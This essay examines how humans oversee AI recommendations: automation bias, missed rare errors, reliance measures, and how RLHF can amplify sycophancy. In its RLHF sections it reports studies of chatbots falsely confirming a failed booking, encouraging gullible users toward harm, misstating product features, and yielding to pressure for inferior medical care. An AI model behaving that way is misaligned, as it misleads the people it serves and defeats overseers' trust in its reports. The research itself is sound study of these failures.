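Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that result. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice despite evidence against it. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, a physician makes an omission error by letting a dangerous renewal through because the AI cleared it, even though the warning signs were in the record.

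Training does not reliably prevent reviewers from accepting wrong recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in mid-2025 with 44 doctors. Each had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors got the original recommendations, and the other half got a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

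Doctors given the original advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those given advice containing errors. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss fell on the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points per case. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so it hardly matters that the version of ChatGPT is now old.

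The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so part of the gap may be help that the group given bad advice missed rather than harm it suffered. A simulated study of 223 health professionals had a better baseline, their accuracy without advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI advice significantly lowered their diagnostic accuracy from that baseline. The review adds that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to check.

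Expertise protects reviewers only partly from wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The share fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. Radiologists might learn to distrust a real product that was wrong this often, but they would also come to trust one that performed well in its first weeks, as they did here after the first ten suggestions.

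### Rare errors

People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in a 2005 laboratory study in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

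Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested in a working hospital whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough to keep the prevalence of cancer at about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session, where the prevalence was 50%. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the session.

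The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since the six readers knew that the later session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain the result, because radiologists should have been at least as motivated when they thought the patients were real. They could not remove this difference by testing high prevalence in ordinary practice, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer.

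Signal detection theory, a standard model of yes-or-no judgements, separates two possible reasons for the extra misses. A person's sensitivity, *d′*, is how well they can tell targets from everything else. Their criterion, *c*, is how much evidence they want before they report one. Let *H* be the share of targets that a person reports and *F* the share of harmless cases that they wrongly report. If *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then:

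*d′ = z(H) − z(F)* and *c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]*

In the clinic, *H* was 0.70 and *F* was 0.20, so *d′* was about 1.37 and *c* about 0.16. In the later session, *H* was 0.88 and *F* was 0.27, so *d′* was about 1.79 and *c* about −0.28. A rough calculation that treats all the readings as independent puts the difference in *c* well beyond chance, but not the difference in *d′*. The radiologists could probably see the cancers about as well in the clinic as in the later session, but in the clinic they wanted more evidence before calling a patient back.

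Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, found the same pattern in 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity raised the criterion a great deal but had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, possibly because journals prefer striking results, so the published average is probably somewhat inflated.

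If the criterion is the problem, teaching reviewers to recognise errors won't help much, because they already can. Changing how often they expect errors is more promising. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explores doing this with known targets, a form of seeded test.

How rare each kind of danger is may matter, as well as how common dangers are overall. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Renewals can also be dangerous for many reasons, so if dangerous ones make up 1% of requests, then pregnancies, failing kidneys and recent hospital discharges must each be rarer than that.

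Most of this research concerns pictures, and the findings may not apply fully to prescriptions or code. If they do, then as an AI becomes more accurate and fewer of its recommendations are wrong, reviewers become less inclined to call any of them wrong, and a larger share of the remaining errors gets through. The total number of accepted errors could still fall, but by a smaller percentage than the AI's errors.

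### Fatigue, hurry and easy approval

Fatigue may well explain part of the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study, but a tester who has approved 50 harmless commands also has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. A rest break would restore a tired reviewer's attention but leave that expectation in place. Caruso and colleagues found larger criterion shifts in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. In ordinary work, an approved command that runs without trouble may act as similar feedback.

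The evidence on time pressure is mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, suggest that people rely on a model's output when checking it would take more time and attention than they have. However, Caruso and colleagues found no reliable link between tight time limits and larger criterion shifts, perhaps because experiments with strict deadlines also tend to use simpler tasks. Time pressure can make over-reliance worse, and it may explain why reviewers at the software company that doubled its output increasingly approved changes without comment. But people also accept bad advice when they aren't rushed. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and still made mistakes.

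Approving is also usually less work than refusing. A user can approve a command with one click, but refusing means interrupting the task and working out what should happen next. Claude Code also lets people approve commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allowed some commands without a prompt. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that remained, so it leaves out the people who found the prompts most tiresome.

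Ibrahim and colleagues argue that an interface without friction signals to users that checking is unnecessary, and that fluent, confident wording makes errors harder to spot. Adding friction can help. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found better results from designs that made people think before they took advice, or that offered a second opinion. Several ways of explaining the AI's reasoning had no clear effect. However, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, and professionals who handle hundreds of cases a week may learn to click through a forced pause.

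### Telling reliance from agreement

To study these causes, researchers need to know when advice changed someone's mind, which an approval alone doesn't show. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore recorded the person's own decision first, then showed the AI's advice and let the person revise. Researchers can then calculate two measures by comparing both decisions and the advice with the right answer.

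- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases in which the person started out wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases in which the person started out right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept the right answer.

An ideal user of advice scores 1 on both RAIR and RSR. Someone who always follows the AI has an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. Both measures leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. This makes sense for measuring the AI's influence, but it excludes every case in which they agreed on a wrong answer. For example, if the physician and the AI each considered a dangerous renewal safe, neither score would change.

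*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. People's first answers differed from the AI's in about a third of cases. In those cases, they adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own right answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong. Assuming people never abandoned an answer that the AI shared, they ended up agreeing with it in roughly 76% of cases. Only about 10 of those 76 percentage points came from people changing their minds, and the rest came from agreement that existed before they saw the advice.

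Berger and colleagues compared this arrangement with one in which a person and the AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this by pairing people who had judged the same cases without advice. The second arrangement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

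However, when the AI was wrong, the arrangement's accuracy was about 12 points lower than that of people who received advice, because the second person sided with the AI's mistake more than half the time. Average accuracy still rose because the AI was right in 77% of cases. Doing worse on the AI's errors is a serious drawback for a safety reviewer, whose job is to catch them. But the arrangement found more of the positive cases, such as cancers and faked videos, in every dataset. Whether it would be safer in a particular workflow depends on how many of the AI's errors fall in the dangerous class.

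Measuring acceptance separately for right and wrong advice can also show when people reject more advice without getting better at telling right from wrong. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people in Britain to decide from lists of symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. For 60 patients with each of two AI models, participants gave a diagnosis, saw the model's diagnosis and could then revise their own. The researchers had trained one model on equal numbers of the three diseases and the other mostly on dengue. They selected cases so that each model was right exactly half the time, so the models made the same number of errors but in different patterns.

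| | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced model | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Model trained mostly on dengue | 0.12 | 0.75 |

The participants knew that dengue was very rare in Europe, and many seem to have given up on a model that kept diagnosing it. Their RSR was higher, at 0.75, but this still means that when they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer in a quarter of cases. Their RAIR of 0.12 means that when they were initially wrong and the AI was right, they corrected their answer in only about an eighth of cases. They followed this model less often, and the changes they did make were more often for the worse, so their higher RSR should not be read as healthy scepticism.

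In the same experiment, participants using the dengue-heavy model became more likely over successive trials to choose dengue even before they saw its advice. After long exposure to an AI, a person's initial decision may already reflect the AI's tendencies, so recording an opinion first does not make a reviewer fully independent. This was a small online study of lay people using an AI that was wrong half the time, and it is worth repeating with professionals who have used the same system for months.

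### Call workers who overrode a faulty score

The most encouraging evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, using public records about the family. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

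The county later discovered that a fault had been feeding the tool wrong data, often zeros in place of real entries. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with the displayed ones. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, and about 30% when it was not. The investigations supported these choices, as caseworkers opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed scores had been too low and for 15% of the others in that range.

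Workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool labelled mandatory, and still investigated 57% of those that the correct score would not have labelled mandatory. However, an unnecessary investigation is a less serious failure than a missed one, and a worker could have good reasons to investigate whatever the score.

The workers' behaviour suggests that they used the tool's score without depending on it, and did not avoid its errors simply by ignoring it. Among cases that the correct score would have labelled mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards.

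These workers had several things that Anthropic's testers lacked. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they had access to the right data even while the tool was using zeros. They had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. They also closed cases routinely, since they investigated only about 45% of calls, and a mistake could leave a real child in danger. Needing a supervisor's approval made refusal harder than it is in Claude Code, but the workers often refused anyway.

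De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary these conditions, so their study does not show which mattered most. The workers' access to separate evidence is the obvious candidate, but it can't explain the whole difference. The testers could see the text of the planted command, which was clearly dangerous, but they lacked a reason to read it after a run of harmless prompts in a project that wasn't theirs. Doctronic's physicians in Utah may have the opposite problem, with every reason to read carefully but only the evidence the AI already has.

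The Allegheny result may also depend on when the workers were hired. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the tool was introduced, who never learn to screen calls without a score, would do as well.

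## AI systems trained to win approval

A reviewer's mistake can affect later cases too, if the organisation trains the AI on its acceptance records. Suppose the operator of the renewal system retrained it on the 10,000 logged decisions, treating approved recommendations as right and refused ones as wrong. With a catch rate of 13.6%, reviewers approve about 52 of the 60 dangerous renewals, and the training would reinforce those recommendations. It would also discourage the roughly 246 correct recommendations that reviewers refuse.

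Developers train most chatbots partly in this way, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### From ratings to behaviour

RLHF starts with people choosing which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. These choices are less reliable than they seem. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's choices, and people failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing the least consistent raters from their data reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

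Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the usual formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

*P = 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))*

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. The formula does not account for which answer is right. Developers usually check a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher. Wu deliberately corrupted training labels and had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of them to halve the reward signal, so the method tolerates considerable noise. But pairwise accuracy barely changed, so a developer watching it would have missed the damage.

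Finally, developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of this step. In this version, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by *e^(βr)*, where *r* is the answer's score and *β* is the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

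Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly, makes a convincing error on 10% and an obvious error on 40%. Raters cannot tell the convincing errors from the right answers, so they give both the same score, and training makes both nine times as likely as before, relative to obvious errors.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50% | 77.6% |
| Convincing errors | 10% | 15.5% |
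| Obvious errors | 40% | 6.9% |

Accuracy rises by more than 27 points, which is a real benefit. If reviewers reject only the obvious errors, the acceptance rate rises from 60% to 93.1%. But they also accept 50% more errors than before, because convincing errors take up some of the probability that obvious errors lose. The share of errors that reviewers accept, *e* in the earlier formula, rises from 20% to 69%.

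### Wrong answers that persuade

The best-known attempt to measure this effect on people is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In one task, a small language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could read the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged answers to 250 questions from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them.

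For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
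|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three. The last two columns compare the two versions of the model only on questions that both got wrong.

The evaluators put no less effort into checking the trained model's programs. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540 for the original model's) and wrote slightly more tests. One faulty program passed all four tests that its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. On the reading task, the trained model invented more plausible quotations and statistics than the original did. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less.

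It is now doubtful that the study shows ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, though researchers often cite it as evidence of this. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, reports serious problems in the code for the reading task. The code cut the stories so short that, by the critics' estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model received none of the story. In the critics' reruns, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

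The critics then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Training with a general reward model now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the story again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the original result, but perhaps not all.

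Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique that includes both sides. They argued that this kind of software commonly cuts long texts, and that a judge without the text is realistic because people with little time cannot check long articles.

The critics are probably right that a competent developer would avoid this set-up, so the study is weak evidence about chatbots in general. But some people do have to judge without the decisive information. A physician who approves prescription renewals from a dispensing record, for example, is in much the same position as a reward model that isn't given the story.

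The replication also covered only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. After training, the critics' model still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody has measured how convincing those errors were. In the worked example above, accuracy rose by a similar amount while convincing errors became more common.

### Harm aimed at a few users

Paid raters usually judge a stranger's conversation, while users rate answers to their own questions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a safety-tuned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give a bad rating when the chatbot mentioned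 it. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot was telling users that the booking had succeeded.

In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drug use or violence. Two percent of the users were designed to be gullible and to reward encouragement, while the other 98% rated answers more sensibly. The trained model encouraged the gullible users and gave the others ordinary, sound advice. It used background details in the conversation to tell the two groups apart, even when those details did not describe anyone as gullible.

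Behaviour like this barely changes an average. Even if the model harmed every gullible user, 98% of its conversations would still be fine. The model scored about the same after training as before on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, which is arguably worse than doing nothing. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking.

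The researchers simulated all the users and chose their weaknesses, so the study can't be used to estimate how often this happens in practice. But it does show that a small model can find a vulnerable minority without anyone intending it to.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar conflict between ratings and results, along with a more promising remedy. They trained shopping assistants that could see product details hidden from the simulated customers. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, one who bought a product without the required feature scored −1, and one who bought a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on the price. Training on ratings given straight after the conversation raised satisfaction but pushed the average score below zero, so customers would have done better, on average, to buy nothing.

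*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often assistants in this setting told customers that a product had a particular feature. RLHF raised the rate from 20.9% to 84.5% when the assistant had no information about the feature, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when its data showed that the feature was missing.

The remedy in *RLHS* is to simulate the purchase and its result and show both to the rater before asking for a rating, so the rater doesn't have to guess the outcome from the assistant's claims. With this change, satisfaction and the customers' actual results both improved. Language models did most of the rating, but the method also did better in a study with human participants. Its value elsewhere depends on the simulation, since one that lacked data on a patient's kidneys would show the rater a successful renewal.

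### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User feedback also contributed to a failure in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

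The update made several changes, including adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. According to the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, the model did well on most of OpenAI's offline tests, including those of behaviour. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Managers had to choose between the good results and the testers' impressions, and they decided to launch the model.

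The company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard partly because such tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. Training had already pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up, so good ratings were weak evidence of anything else. The testers' vague unease was more useful because it did not come from those ratings.

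Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates. These changes are sensible, but the company published no scores from the tests, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the favourable evidence was or how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

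### Flattering advice and medical advice

People seem to prefer flattering advice, even when it makes them behave worse. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

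The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more candid one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot were about one point more certain, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The preference was modest, and the experiment measured intentions rather than actual apologies. Still, a developer who optimised for these ratings would be rewarding the worse advice.

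Medical advice is easier to check against a right answer, and the person asking is often not the patient. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, built 450 cases from clinical guidance on children, older adults and animals. One AI played the physician or vet, another played the caregiver (a parent, an adult child or a pet owner), and a third judged the advice. In some conversations, the caregiver kept asking for a clinically inferior option for up to five turns. In the neutral ones, the caregiver asked follow-up questions without stating a preference.

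The last two columns show the share of cases in which the model's advice became inappropriate by the fifth turn, counting only cases in which its first answer to the neutral question was appropriate.

| Model | First answer appropriate | Became inappropriate, neutral caregiver | Became inappropriate, caregiver wanted inferior care |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.1% | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4% | 3.9% | 33.9% |
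| Kimi K2.5 | 88.0% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.9% | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74.4% | 40.8% | 74.9% |

A test that stopped at the first answer would have missed most of these failures. When the caregiver wanted inferior care, Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7.1% of these cases on the first turn, rising to 42.0% after a single follow-up. In one conversation, it offered unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who was spitting up, while noting the clinical objections. The judge rated the potential harm as moderate or severe in 78% to 91% of the failures, depending on the model. Caregivers who get the treatment they asked for will presumably accept the advice, so acceptance rates would tend to rise as care got worse.

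The size of the effect is uncertain. Two medical trainees reviewed a sample of conversations. In the subset that allowed a direct comparison, the caregiver's preference raised the failure rate by 20.0 percentage points in one trainee's ratings and 16.7 in the other's, compared with 46.7 in the AI judge's. The simulated caregivers were also more persistent than many real ones would be, and the study does not establish that training on approval caused the failures.

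Adding an instruction to put the patient's care first helped somewhat. When caregivers used various styles of pressure to seek inferior care for children, the instruction cut the failure rate from 56.7% to 42.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40.1% to 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When approval tracks correctness

Approval is still evidence of quality. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and in the corrected version of Wen's reading task, training on general human preferences made the model much more accurate. The effect of training for approval depends on what raters reward.

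Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of answers to choose from, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on those where correction had.

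A model's existing knowledge also limits how much training increases sycophancy. In their analysis, the change in sycophancy is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of answers that agreed with the user before training. It is 0.25 when the model agrees half the time but only about 0.01 when it agrees 1% of the time. If a model almost always corrects a particular mistake, training has few agreeing answers to amplify. Very strong optimisation can still favour a rare answer with an extreme score.

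Developers could also subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy but did not test it in training. Applying the penalty requires software that reliably detects agreement, and someone has to know that the user is wrong. Knowing this is feasible for trivia questions but much harder for a patient's account of their own symptoms.

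Approval is most likely to remain a reliable sign that an answer is correct when the system has enough information to find the right answer and the rater has enough information and time to recognise it. Clinicians can easily judge whether a refill should last 30 or 90 days, so training on their approvals would probably improve that part of a renewal system. The same training would not help the system detect a danger that only a missing blood test would have revealed.

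It may also matter whether the rater wanted a particular answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it. Nobody appears to have tested this directly. If it is true, satisfaction scores from patients who came for a refill would be riskier to train on than clinicians' approvals, even though patients' scores are cheaper to collect.

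## Average accuracy when dangerous cases are rare

In the example of 10,000 renewal requests, the AI is right 98.41% of the time. A system that cleared every request without reading it would be right 99% of the time, because it would be wrong only about the 100 dangerous ones. Statisticians use the term "accuracy paradox" for this effect, in which a rule that ignores rare cases can have higher average accuracy than a rule that catches some of them.

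Compared with clearing every request, the AI gets one more right answer for each dangerous request it flags and one fewer for each safe request it flags. It flags 40 dangerous requests and 99 safe ones, so it gets 59 fewer right answers overall. A system can be more accurate than the clear-everything rule only if more than half of its flags are correct. That is a strange requirement for a safety check, since most people would keep a smoke alarm even if most of its alarms were for burnt toast.

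### Measures that allow for rarity

Several other measures give the rare class more weight. The table shows some of them for the original AI, a more cautious AI that flags 95% of dangerous requests and 10% of safe ones, and two rules that need no AI.

| | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear every request | 99.00% | 0% | no flags | 50.0% | 0 |
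| Original AI | 98.41% | 40% | 28.8% | 69.5% | 0.33 |
| Cautious AI | 90.05% | 95% | 8.8% | 92.5% | 0.27 |
| Flag every request | 1.00% | 100% | 1.0% | 50.0% | 0 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of safe cases that the system clears. For the original AI, it is the average of 40% and 99%, or 69.5%. Both of the rules that need no AI score only 50%, the same as a coin toss. But balanced accuracy can change little even when many more flags are false. If the original AI flagged 198 safe requests instead of 99, its balanced accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point, while its precision would drop from 28.8% to 16.8%.

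The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how closely the flags match the dangers. Let *TP* and *FN* be the dangerous requests that the system flags and clears, and *FP* and *TN* the safe requests that it flags and clears. Then:

*MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]*

A value of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. For the two rules that need no AI, the formula divides by zero, and the convention is to report 0. The coefficient is hard to inflate because a system needs both good recall and reliable flags to score well. At 1% prevalence, though, it can rank the less safe system higher. More than nine in ten of the cautious AI's flags are false, so its coefficient is lower than the original AI's, even though it lets 5 dangerous requests through and the original lets 60 through.

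Most systems give each case a score and flag those above a threshold. Everything in the table also depends on this threshold, which the operator can change. The ROC curve plots recall against the share of safe cases flagged, at every threshold. The area under it, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it is AUPRC. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 at any prevalence, but an AUPRC of about 0.01 when prevalence is 1%.

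The original AI and the cautious AI could be the same model with two thresholds. Joining their two points on a ROC plot with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.94. A hospital that bought the model because of that figure would not know whether to expect 60 missed dangerous cases or 5.

AUROC also ignores prevalence, so it can be high even when nearly all the flags are false. Many researchers therefore recommend AUPRC for rare classes, for example in *As easy as APC* (2021). McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that this is bad general advice. AUROC depends on the average false-flag rate when each dangerous case's score is used as the threshold. AUPRC depends on the same rates, each divided by the share of all cases that the system would flag at that threshold. That share is tiny near the top of the ranking, so AUPRC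 gives errors there far more weight.

Suppose the tenth dangerous request is in 21st place in the AI's ranking, just behind a safe one, and the 95th is in 6,000th place, also just behind a safe one. Swapping either pair into the right order raises AUROC by the same amount, but swapping the pair near the top raises AUPRC about 9,000 times as much as swapping the other. Yet the request in 21st place would probably be flagged anyway, while the one in 6,000th place may be missed and hurt somebody. McDermott and colleagues argue that when misses do serious harm, a metric should favour fixing mistakes at low scores, however rare the class is. AUROC doesn't do this either, since it gives all such mistakes equal weight. AUPRC makes more sense when an organisation wants to fill a few places on a programme with the right people.

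### Putting a price on each error

A more direct approach is to weight each error by the harm it does and add up the total. If a false flag counts as 1 unit of harm, roughly a clinician's phone call, and a missed danger counts as 500, the original AI causes 30,099 units, from 60 misses and 99 false flags. The cautious AI causes 3,490, from 5 misses and 990 false flags, although its accuracy is more than eight percentage points lower. Clearing every case causes 50,000. Flagging every case causes 9,900, less than a third of the original AI's total, with an accuracy of 1%.

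These totals assume that the clinician recognises every dangerous request that the system flags, but the evidence on human reviewers makes that doubtful. The cautious AI still has the lower total if clinicians recognise the same share of flagged dangers under either system and that share is above about 3%. However, it needs nearly eight times as many clinician reviews (1,085 against 139), so an organisation without enough staff couldn't use it at this threshold.

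The best threshold follows from the costs. Let *p* be the probability that a request is dangerous, *c_FN* the cost of a missed danger and *c_FP* the cost of a false flag. Clearing the request costs *p × c_FN* on average, and flagging it costs *(1 − p) × c_FP*. Flagging is cheaper when *(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN*, which rearranges to:

*p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)*

If missing a dangerous request is 500 times as bad as flagging a safe one, a clinician should see any request with more than a 1-in-501 chance of being dangerous, or about 0.2%. The average request has a 1% chance, which is why flagging everything beats the original AI. Even among the requests the original AI clears, 0.61% are dangerous, about three times the threshold. The cautious AI reduces that share to 0.06%, which is below the threshold.

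The rule requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 0.2% of the requests given a probability of 0.2% are dangerous. AUROC cannot test this because it depends only on how the requests are ranked. If a faulty update halved every probability, the AUROC would stay the same, but many dangerous requests would fall below the threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), which compares 32 measures, therefore recommends reporting a calibration plot and a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit, alongside AUROC.

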